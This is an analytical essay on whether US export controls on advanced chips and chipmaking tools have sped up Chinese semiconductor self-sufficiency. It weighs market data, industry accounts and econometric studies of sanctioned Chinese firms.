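# Do US chip export controls backfire by speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency?

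## What the argument says, who makes it and what the controls restrict

Export controls are government rules that ban certain sales abroad or require the seller to get a licence first. The United States has used them against the Chinese technology company Huawei since 2019. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to all of China, covering the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence and the machines that make such chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a further rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk that the chips would be passed on to China, according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

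Critics argue that the export controls are self-defeating because China would have kept buying American chips and chipmaking machines if Washington had allowed it, and the controls made Chinese firms build their own. Whether the critics are right depends partly on which component of an AI chip is being considered, because the controls restricted different components at different times.

### What an AI chip needs

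An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Nvidia and Huawei design the processors that do the arithmetic but have relied on foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs, to produce them. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading Chinese one is SMIC. Foundries name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, so a chip of the same size can do more computing.

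Lithography machines print the circuits with light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still reach 7nm, and perhaps 5nm, if the foundry prints a layer in several passes. This is slow, requires very good etching and deposition tools, and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. In a mid-2026 podcast with Grace Shao (*Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*), Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, put SMIC's yield above 90 per cent for smartphone chips and much lower for the larger and more complicated AI processors.

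A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung lead in making it. Developers program Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA, and Huawei's through one called CANN. A team with years of work in CUDA loses a lot by switching, even to a chip with the same rated speed.

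### What each control cut off

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications. But the listing did not stop HiSilicon, the affiliate that designs Huawei's chips, from sending its designs to foundries outside the United States.

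A rule announced in May 2020 closed a gap in the US sanctions on Huawei. It covered chips that any foundry made to Huawei's designs with certain American equipment, and in practice it ended Huawei's access to TSMC. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, quoted Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complaining of Huawei's "indigenization effort". So Huawei was already trying to replace American technology more than two years before the controls that most of the debate is about, though it was itself under sanctions by then. China as a whole lost access to EUV machines in 2019, according to The Standard's *Huawei bets on speed over shrinking transistors to sidestep US chip sanctions*.

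The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They stopped sales to China of leading accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and restricted equipment for Chinese factories making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds as 16nm or 14nm for processors with three-dimensional transistors, 18nm for working memory and 128 layers for flash storage. Americans now needed a licence to support production at these factories, and suppliers needed one to send parts to Chinese makers of chip tools.

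Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed just within the limits. In October 2023 the US government changed the limits to cover several of these chips and restricted some older DUV machines. It also extended the licence requirement for chips to more countries, to make resale to China harder.

The US restricted HBM last, in a package of 2 December 2024 that also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). Huawei had expected this and, by Triolo's account, stockpiled Korean HBM earlier that year. None of these measures restricted CUDA directly, but Chinese developers lose access to it to the extent that they lose the Nvidia chips it runs on.

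A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, but a ban on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can supply to them. The controls may therefore have helped Chinese suppliers through one rule and held them back through another, sometimes on the same day.

### Who says the controls backfire

Triolo made the case early and in detail. In *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (American Affairs, spring 2024), he wrote that the controls' most important effect on the Chinese industry was to "massively incentivize designing U.S. technology out" of it. He was blunter in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), where he argued that the controls had "added rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts and that the American strategy of restricting access to choke points had failed. He predicted that by 2028 new Chinese factories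 would be able to run with half their tools made in China, even without state support. Much of the evidence in these essays comes from industry insiders whom Triolo does not name because the subject is sensitive in China, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Triolo is also a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that helps companies cope with such trade restrictions.

The best-known statement of the argument is from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei on 21 May 2025, he called the export control "a failure" and said that it had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development" (Dyos 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). According to the Reuters account in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), Huang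 was attacking the "AI diffusion rule" in particular, a Biden-era plan that sorted the world into three tiers of access to chips. Later quotations tend to omit this. Huang has a plain commercial interest, since he expected the Chinese AI market to be worth about $50 billion the following year. Triolo defends him on this point, arguing that chip firms plan five to ten years ahead and that critics who look at the share price overlook how lost revenue affects research budgets. This is a fair point about how such companies work, but the interest it describes is still commercial, even if longer-term.

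In mid-2026 Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun, known in English as Eric Xu, credited the United States with "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", in the translation given by TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*. Huawei has strong reasons to tell Washington that sanctions are futile and Beijing that its support is working. Xu also acknowledged that Huawei's chip production was some years behind, which is easier to believe because it supports neither message. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC.

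Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute whose supporters include corporations, set out the most complete short version of the argument on 10 June 2026 in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026). He grants that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced firms to accept worse technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

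Defenders of the controls also have a stake. Chris McGuire, one of the most active, worked on technology policy in the government that imposed them, so he is partly defending his own record.

### How the argument runs

The argument starts from what Chinese firms wanted before the controls. According to Triolo, they wanted the best equipment in the world, as their competitors did, and largely ignored official targets for buying Chinese. He recalls senior Huawei officials asking why they would write their own phone operating system if they could use Google's Android. Reluctance to buy Chinese equipment also kept Chinese toolmakers small. A new etching machine becomes reliable by running in a factory at high volume, and no factory manager will risk a production line's yield on an unproven machine.

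Denying the factory the better product breaks that deadlock, because it then has to try the local one. Fear of being cut off has the same effect. Triolo found that nearly all the leading Chinese foundries and memory makers were testing domestic tools, even where they could still buy Western ones. Castro makes the same point about AI companies, which cannot rely on a supplier that the next rule change may remove. If this is right, the controls influence what Chinese companies buy well beyond the goods on the control lists.

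The local suppliers then improve, because they have revenue to spend on research and customers who report faults. Triolo gives two examples. After October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their staff from advanced Chinese factories, and Chinese and Japanese competitors moved in and learned from the machines left behind. AI developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu also began helping Huawei improve its CANN software, which almost nobody had used while Nvidia's chips were easy to get. In 2025, companies offering computing services on Huawei hardware still told Triolo privately that it was hard to work with. A year later, he thought the gap was closing.

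State money strengthens the effect, but it is also the weakest part of the argument, because the state was spending long before the controls. Beijing launched Project 02, a national programme for chipmaking equipment, in 2008. American officials cite this history, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) states that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades". Triolo calls the claim that China always aggressively pursued self-reliance erroneous. The two positions are closer than they sound. The state could have wanted independence for years while companies kept buying American products, and in that case the controls changed the companies' minds. Triolo quotes a remark he has heard from people in the Chinese industry, that the controls "are helping China achieve its industrial policy goals",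 which implies that the goals already existed.

Meanwhile, American firms lose sales, and with them some of the money for their next products. Castro adds that the United States loses influence as developers who learn Chinese platforms stop contributing to American ones. Triolo also counts China's retaliation as a harm, including its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States and its licensing of heavy rare earths and magnets since April 2025. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) records the ban. Retaliation is a separate argument against the controls, because it would hold even if they had not speeded up Chinese chipmaking.

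The last step in the argument is that American suppliers do not regain the market they lost. Castro observes that Chinese agencies and industry associations now resist American suppliers even when Washington relaxes its rules, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip. This fits the argument, but it also means that Beijing chose to close part of the market. Triolo does not seem to think the loss is permanent everywhere. He writes that relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools is the only way Washington can now hold back China's toolmakers, which makes sense only if Chinese factories would buy American machines again when they could.

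### Three claims that need separate tests

The word "backfire" covers at least three claims, and evidence for the first is often offered as if it settled the last.

The weak claim is that the controls raised domestic substitution, meaning that Chinese buyers replaced foreign chips, tools and software with Chinese ones faster than they otherwise would have. Rising Chinese market shares are some evidence for this. Stronger evidence would be a sharper rise in restricted products than in similar unrestricted ones, or more switching by firms subject to the rules than by comparable firms that weren't. If substitution rose just as fast where no control applied, or had been rising at the same rate before the controls, Chinese policy would be the more likely cause. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* reports that Beijing has also issued orders to buy domestic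 chips, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of Chinese policy.

The middle claim is that Chinese chipmaking is now more capable than it would have been without the controls. This is harder to test, because it compares the real industry with one that nobody can observe, in which SMIC might own EUV machines and Huawei might still use TSMC. An industry insider told Triolo that SMIC's work on advanced processors probably "would have gone nowhere" if Huawei had kept TSMC, which supports the claim, at least for SMIC. But losing TSMC also left Huawei's designers without a world-class manufacturer and cut the phone sales that paid for their research, so a country's factories can improve while its chips get worse. Better tools, higher yields and more research at the affected firms would support the claim, while factories stuck at low yields on overstretched DUV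 machines, or firms that cut research as their income fell, would weaken it.

In the 2026 podcast, Triolo said that "of course" the controls had reduced China's ability to make advanced AI processors on a par with Nvidia's, but that they had accelerated "key parts" of the industry, toolmaking above all. His concession deserves weight because he is one of the policy's most persistent critics. It means that the middle claim is probably false for AI processors today, whether or not it holds for tools. The hope or fear of a stronger Chinese industry therefore depends on gains in toolmaking leading to better chips later.

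The strong claim is that the controls leave the United States worse off by its own standard. Officials set that standard in 2022 when they tied the new rules to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, as Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records. By December 2024 the Commerce Department was naming two objectives, to slow China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry, and a policy can achieve one without the other. For AI, the useful measure is the total computing power that Chinese developers can reach, whether it is made in China or bought, smuggled or rented from abroad. The controls have increased that total only if the extra domestic production exceeds the foreign supply they removed. Huawei's growth alone does not show this, since Huawei could double its output and still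 replace only a fraction of the missing Nvidia chips.

The strong claim could also hold because of the controls' effect on American firms. If lost Chinese sales cut Nvidia's or the toolmakers' research enough to slow them down, the US lead could shrink even while China had less computing power. Showing this would require evidence from the firms' research spending and products, since lost revenue alone does not establish it.

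Triolo looks instead at the AI models, and argues that a gap of two or three months between the best Chinese and American ones is too small to call the controls a success. The gap is relevant but not decisive, because Chinese companies still train models on Nvidia chips that they reach remotely in other countries, and the gap might have been smaller or gone if they had free access to those chips at home. People also disagree about when the lead matters, and no measurement will resolve that. Castro judges the policy by the competitor that the United States will face in the long run. Triolo describes the driving idea behind the controls as slowing China down so that the United States would reach some advanced level of AI first. For anyone who holds that idea, a delay of a few years is the purpose of the controls.

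## Evidence from the market: what Chinese firms now build and buy

Both sides of the debate accept that Chinese firms make more of their own chips, chipmaking tools and AI software than in October 2022. They disagree about the cause, and about how much of the change is extra output rather than just the absence of foreign competitors.

### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. HiSilicon designed its main processor, and SMIC manufactured it at 7nm. Washington had tried to hold both companies at 10nm, and the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to technology older than 14nm. Chinese state media took the phone as proof that the sanctions had failed.

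SMIC made the chip without EUV machines by printing layers in several passes on DUV machines. Each pass prints part of the pattern and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. The extra passes mean the factory finishes fewer wafers (the silicon discs it cuts into chips), and a misalignment can ruin a chip. The method was not new. TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips without EUV by 2018, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

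Outsiders could only guess at SMIC's yield. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a podcast recorded soon after the launch, the chip analyst Dylan Patel mentioned a leaked figure, which he called hearsay, that put SMIC's defects per square centimetre at about twice TSMC's. He thought the yield was respectable because early benchmarks varied little from phone to phone, and a poor process usually produces uneven chips.

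A defect rate that is acceptable for phone chips can be far too high for AI accelerators, which are much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82 per cent of chips of one square centimetre would have no defects, but only 30 per cent of chips of six square centimetres. This difference in size probably explains much of the gap that Triolo describes between SMIC's yields on phone chips and on AI processors.

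SMIC began this work before the October 2022 rules. CSIS found that SMIC was selling simpler 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest, and that it had been working on the process used for the Mate 60's chip since at least early 2020. In early 2020, Huawei was already on the Entity List, but TSMC could still make its chips. When Huawei later lost access to TSMC, SMIC gained a large customer that had no other supplier.

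The phone also did not show that China could make chips with its own machines. Industry experts told CSIS that all the Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm factory needs. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but the listing carried a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" at 10nm and below, and most machines that work at 14nm also work at 7nm. Between November 2020 and April 2021, US officials approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Huawei had replaced a Taiwanese foundry with a Chinese one that still ran on foreign machines, many of them bought legally, which is better evidence that the controls had gaps than that they sped up Chinese self-sufficiency.

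### Who sells AI chips in China

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). At Computex in May 2025 he put its share at about 50 per cent. He was campaigning against the controls both times, so an independent count is more useful.

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent of the Chinese market for data-centre AI accelerators and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to the latest figures from the market research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The next four were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7 per cent, Cambricon with 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

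These figures imply that Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 chips and that Huawei's rose by about half as many. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also shipped more chips than a year earlier, which made up part of the remaining shortfall. ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products made up the 34 per cent, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Nvidia cannot sell those two directly in China, so any there arrived by other routes.

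Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said on 17 September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China on Huawei's own figures, though he said data on Nvidia's sales there were hard to collect, according to the transcript in ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). IDC's count contradicts him for the first half of the year, but he may have been right by September. Xu also said that Huawei could not make enough chips for its Chinese customers. Huawei had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei can raise prices that much without losing its customers, it is short of chips and probably faces little competition.

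The choice of chip also depends on the type of work. By July 2026 Chinese chips held more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips.

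Market share is a poor measure of whether the controls backfired, because it rises when a competitor leaves. Suppose a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones a year. If a ban then cuts off the foreign chips and domestic output stays at 20, the domestic share rises from 20 to 100 per cent, but the country buys a fifth as many chips as before. China's case is less extreme, since Huawei's output did grow. But if Nvidia had shipped as many chips in early 2026 as it did a year earlier, and everyone else had shipped what they actually did, Huawei's share would have been about 22 per cent instead of 28. Market share also doesn't reflect how powerful each chip is.

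### Chipmaking tools

Critics of the controls are most confident of their case in toolmaking. The leading Chinese firms are Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines; AMEC, best known for etching; and Piotech, which specialises in deposition. Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 per cent by value of the equipment bought in China in 2023, according to Gregory Allen's late-2024 report for CSIS, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The brokerage Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent. Nearly all of this equipment was for older process nodes. The share has very likely risen since, but to reach the 50 per cent that Triolo expects in new factories by 2028, it would have to be about three to five times its 2023 level.

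Triolo attributes part of the growth to the October 2022 rules, which forced American engineers out of advanced Chinese factories and let local toolmakers take over some of their work and learn from it. Industry sources told CSIS that the Americans had helped plan factories, install and repair equipment, and train staff, and that some firms had also done contract research on advanced processes for Chinese customers.

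The same rules also hurt these toolmakers. Until October 2022 they could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts, but the rules ended both. The controls therefore brought them customers while making their machines harder to build, and it is not obvious which effect was larger. Allen found that the Chinese firms grew very fast both before and after the controls, though revenue growth slowed somewhat after 2022. If the rules had set off a boom, growth should have sped up.

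But stockpiling is another possible cause of the slowdown, as Allen acknowledges. Chinese chipmakers expected further restrictions and rushed to buy foreign machines while they could. The three largest American toolmakers increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). In July 2024 the heads of two European suppliers, ASML and ASM, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less for a while because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. So in the short run, fear of the controls led Chinese chipmakers to spend a good deal of money on foreign tools. Allen's figures stop in 2024, and Chinese suppliers may have gained faster once the stockpiling ended.

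### Software

Hardware figures leave out the move from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN, which developers such as DeepSeek have been helping to improve. Huawei encouraged this in September 2025 by announcing plans to release CANN as open source, according to Caixin Global (2025). It also promised that by the end of that year it would open the interfaces to CANN's compiler, the program that translates developers' code into chip instructions, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Unveils Next-Gen Ascend Chips, SuperPoDs, and UnifiedBus Interconnect*. Around the same time, the internet company Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to Chinese hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025).

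Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, gave a different reason for CANN's progress at the September 2026 session. He said that software had been the main obstacle for Ascend two years earlier, because a generation of researchers had grown up with CUDA. Since then, he said, models had become more intricate, and the standard tools no longer made efficient use of the chips. Leading labs had to write more of the low-level code themselves, in new programming languages whose compilers work with several makes of chip. CUDA matters much less to a lab that works this way. Liao was selling Ascend chips, so he had a reason to say that the gap had narrowed. But if his explanation is right, some of the move away from CUDA would have happened without export controls, and in other countries too.

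### Whether China would have done it anyway

Allen replies to critics that China set out to replace foreign chip technology long before the controls. In 2006, a national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2015, a state investment fund bought a stake in AMEC, and the government published targets under its Made in China 2025 industrial plan. One target was for Chinese firms to supply half the equipment for 90nm to 32nm production before 2020. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

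The Naura payment is weak evidence for his case. It came before the October 2022 rules, but after Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips in April 2018 and after the measures against Huawei and SMIC. The plans of 2006 and 2015 are better evidence because no comparable US controls were in force then.

Triolo replies that companies largely ignored Made in China 2025 until the controls forced them to act. The tool figures support the first part of his claim. If Chinese toolmakers had only 10 or 15 per cent of the market in 2023, years after they were supposed to supply half of some older equipment, the target had plainly not persuaded many factories to buy Chinese tools. The figures give weaker support to the claim that the controls forced companies to act, because the controls had not raised the share much by 2023 either.

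Allen's critics sometimes overlook how much he concedes. He describes the ZTE case as a turning point for both political leaders and companies, and he cites the memory-chip maker YMTC, which put more than 800 people to work in 2019 on removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. It acted out of fear, as Triolo's account would predict. Allen calls this strong evidence that the controls increased the desire for Chinese tools, but he argues that wanting better tools doesn't mean being able to make them. He also suggests that this desire was already close to its maximum by 2022. If so, the later rules added little to China's motivation while making foreign help harder to get, and critics have a good case against the measures of 2018 to 2020 but a much weaker one against those of 2022, the ones they usually attack.

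One way to test whether export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency is to look at industries that Washington left alone. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any export controls, which shows that it can build a world-leading industry without that pressure. The solar and chip industries overlap, and Naura makes equipment for both. Within the chip industry, Bernstein found in September 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than export controls do. But Washington deliberately restricted the hardest technologies, where progress would likely be slow even if the controls had sped it up.

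Chris McGuire, the former official who defends the controls, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei had designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, on paper, in 2019. This was the first Ascend 910, which TSMC manufactured and which had better specifications than Nvidia's V100. He said that after losing TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and that the one it then made was substantially worse. Huawei was therefore already a rival to Nvidia before it lost TSMC, and without the controls it might have gone on designing chips for the best foundry in the world.

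McGuire's example also slightly supports Huang's argument. Nvidia held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market when Huawei's chip had better specifications than Nvidia's, so good specifications were not enough to win customers away from CUDA. The controls made Huawei's chips worse but also removed much of its customers' reason to refuse them.

### What happened when Washington reopened sales

Washington has twice lifted controls on selected chips, which should have brought Chinese firms back if the controls were what kept them from buying American. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then reversed the decision that summer on condition that Nvidia hand over 15 per cent of the revenue. By late August some customers had licences but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, according to Fortune (2025). In September Beijing was pressing China's large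 technology companies to stop buying the chips that Nvidia made for them, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025), and Semafor reported a ban on some models.

President Trump then approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025. Shipments stalled in early 2026, when Tom's Hardware described Nvidia as struggling to find a product that both governments would accept. Beijing now requires companies to get its approval before importing Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to a Reuters report summarised in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter it reported in November 2026. This was about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue worldwide.

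On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the US approval still stood and that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

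Critics take this as proof that the controls did permanent damage, because Chinese leaders will no longer depend on suppliers that Washington can cut off. Xu made a similar point in September, saying that Huawei's chips might be less advanced but customers would not have to worry every day about whether they could get them. The timing supports this reading. Beijing had wanted independence since at least 2006, yet it let Nvidia take nearly the whole market and restricted purchases only after several rounds of American controls.

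On the other reading, Beijing would have protected its chipmakers even without the controls, once they had usable products. The timing fits this reading about as well. In 2018 Beijing had no reason to keep Nvidia out, because there was little to buy instead. By 2025 Huawei had a usable product, and the government replaced imports as it had planned to since 2015.

The purchase limits show that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, since Beijing would not otherwise need to ration them. When customers were able to buy, they spent $2.4 billion on an older generation in a single quarter. This counts against the claim that Chinese buyers have permanently abandoned Nvidia, though Beijing can make Nvidia's loss of sales just as lasting by keeping the limits in place.

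The reopening was also a weak test of what would have happened without export controls. Washington allowed sales of chips that were behind Nvidia's best, under licences it could withdraw, to customers who had just seen it change its policy on the H20. A cautious buyer might have refused those chips but still have bought Nvidia's newest ones for years if Washington had never restricted them.

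## Evidence from statistical studies of firms hit by US controls

US controls and Chinese policy changed over the same years, so market figures cannot separate their effects. Economists have tried to do so by comparing Chinese firms hit by a US rule with similar firms that were not. Some found that the restricted firms did more research and filed more patents, while others found that they invented less and shrank.

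### How the comparison works

Nearly all these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Washington bars some Chinese firms from buying an American component. Average annual research spending at the restricted firms rises from 10 million yuan before the rule to 15 million after it, while at unrestricted firms it rises from 8 million to 11 million. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two increases, 5 million minus 3 million, or 2 million yuan a year per firm.

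The subtraction removes anything that affected all the firms equally, such as economic growth. The resulting estimate is right only if both groups' spending would have grown by the same amount without the rule. Researchers check whether the groups' spending grew by similar amounts before the rule, which can support this assumption but not prove it. The estimate is too high if Washington picked firms that were about to expand their research anyway, and too low if the rule frightened unrestricted firms into doing more research too.

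### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The study with the best comparison group, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a rule much older than the chip controls. The "China Military Catch-All Rule" of June 2007 required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes. Many exporters could not determine their customers' ties to the military, so they avoided risky sales altogether.

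Washington's draft of July 2006 covered 77 groups of products. After public comments, officials reviewed how much military value each group had, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 groups and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only some of the 18. All these firms had bought goods that Washington considered restricting, so they were probably more alike than importers chosen at random.

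After the rule, the value of controlled goods that exposed firms imported from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Purchases from other countries did not make up the loss, and the exposed firms' total imports of these goods fell by 55.4 per cent. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patent applications by 41.3 per cent and the number of inventors named on each year's applications by 30.4 per cent. Private firms drove the increase. Patenting rose in unrelated fields as well as in those of the controlled goods, so the firms were doing more than replacing lost inputs.

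The Chinese companies that make the controlled goods matter more for self-sufficiency, because they could replace American suppliers. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent, while their research spending and other patenting did not measurably change. The percentage is large because these companies had filed almost no such patents before. The increase was about 0.07 applications per firm a year, or one for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to infer who supplied whom before 2007 from tax invoices that begin in 2014. A company that became a supplier because it had developed a good substitute would therefore be treated as if it had always been one, which could exaggerate the effect.

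The rise in research spending is less certain than the rise in patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each exposed firm with a similar one, the patent result held but the spending result was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. About two-thirds of the firms in the main sample had reported no research spending before the rule, and percentage changes from zero depend heavily on the formula used to calculate them. The share of firms doing any research, a simpler measure, rose by 3.6 percentage points. Beijing's 2006 science plan is also a possible rival cause, if it favoured the militarily useful technologies that stayed on Washington's list.

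The study is good evidence that cutting off a foreign product makes Chinese firms try harder, which is one step in the backfire argument, but it is weaker evidence that the firms became more capable. The exposed firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research raised productivity. The United States also acted alone in 2007, so a firm developing a substitute could still buy foreign machines to make it. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, have no other source of EUV lithography machines.

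### Firms on the Entity List

Most other studies look at the Entity List, which names particular companies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that sanctioned manufacturers raised their research intensity, the ratio of research spending to firm size, by 16.58 per cent in the following year. They attribute this to subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks, but found little or no gain in research output. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, estimated that patent applications rose by about 66 per cent.

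*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that sanctioned firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents, or 14.0 per cent fewer after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts and found that revenue fell by 58 per cent, assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent.

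| Study | Sanctioned firms | Years of data | Comparison firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Other publicly traded manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies | 2017–2022 | All other publicly traded companies outside finance | Patent applications up about 66% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturers and IT firms | 2015–2022 | Matched on productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No change in research spending |
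| Cao and colleagues | Firms with patents, sanctioned 2013–2019 | 2006–2021 | Matched on sector and patent history | Patents down 9.9% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | 2012–2024 | Weighted to resemble the sanctioned firms | Revenue down 58% |

The studies disagree partly because some measure research spending as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctioned firms' assets fell by about 6 per cent in the first year while their research spending stayed the same, so the ratio rose. They suggest that this explains the gains in earlier studies, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a 6 per cent fall in assets raises the ratio by only about 6.4 per cent. They also acknowledge that Hu and colleagues found a rise in research spending itself, though without correcting for how the US government chooses its targets.

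That choice matters a great deal because officials add firms that look strategically important. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be added. The 30 companies that Zhang and colleagues studied already filed far more patents than the thousands of ordinary companies in the comparison group, and might have pulled further ahead even without sanctions. Their estimate is also suspiciously large, and correcting it makes it larger. They read the 66 per cent straight off a logarithmic scale, and the correct conversion gives about 94 per cent. However, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched sanctioned firms with similar ones and still found more innovation among the sanctioned firms.

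The studies also count different patents. Cao and colleagues used a worldwide database, left out minor types of patent and counted each invention once. Zhang and colleagues used a Chinese database and included minor types, so inventions made up only about half their total. According to *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), sanctioned manufacturers filed about 28 per cent more invention patents between their listing and 2023 than they otherwise would have, but the share approved within 18 months fell by nearly 4 percentage points, from a typical level of about 9 per cent. Quick approval is an imperfect sign of quality because Chinese examiners give priority to fields that Beijing favours, but the share approved at any time also fell.

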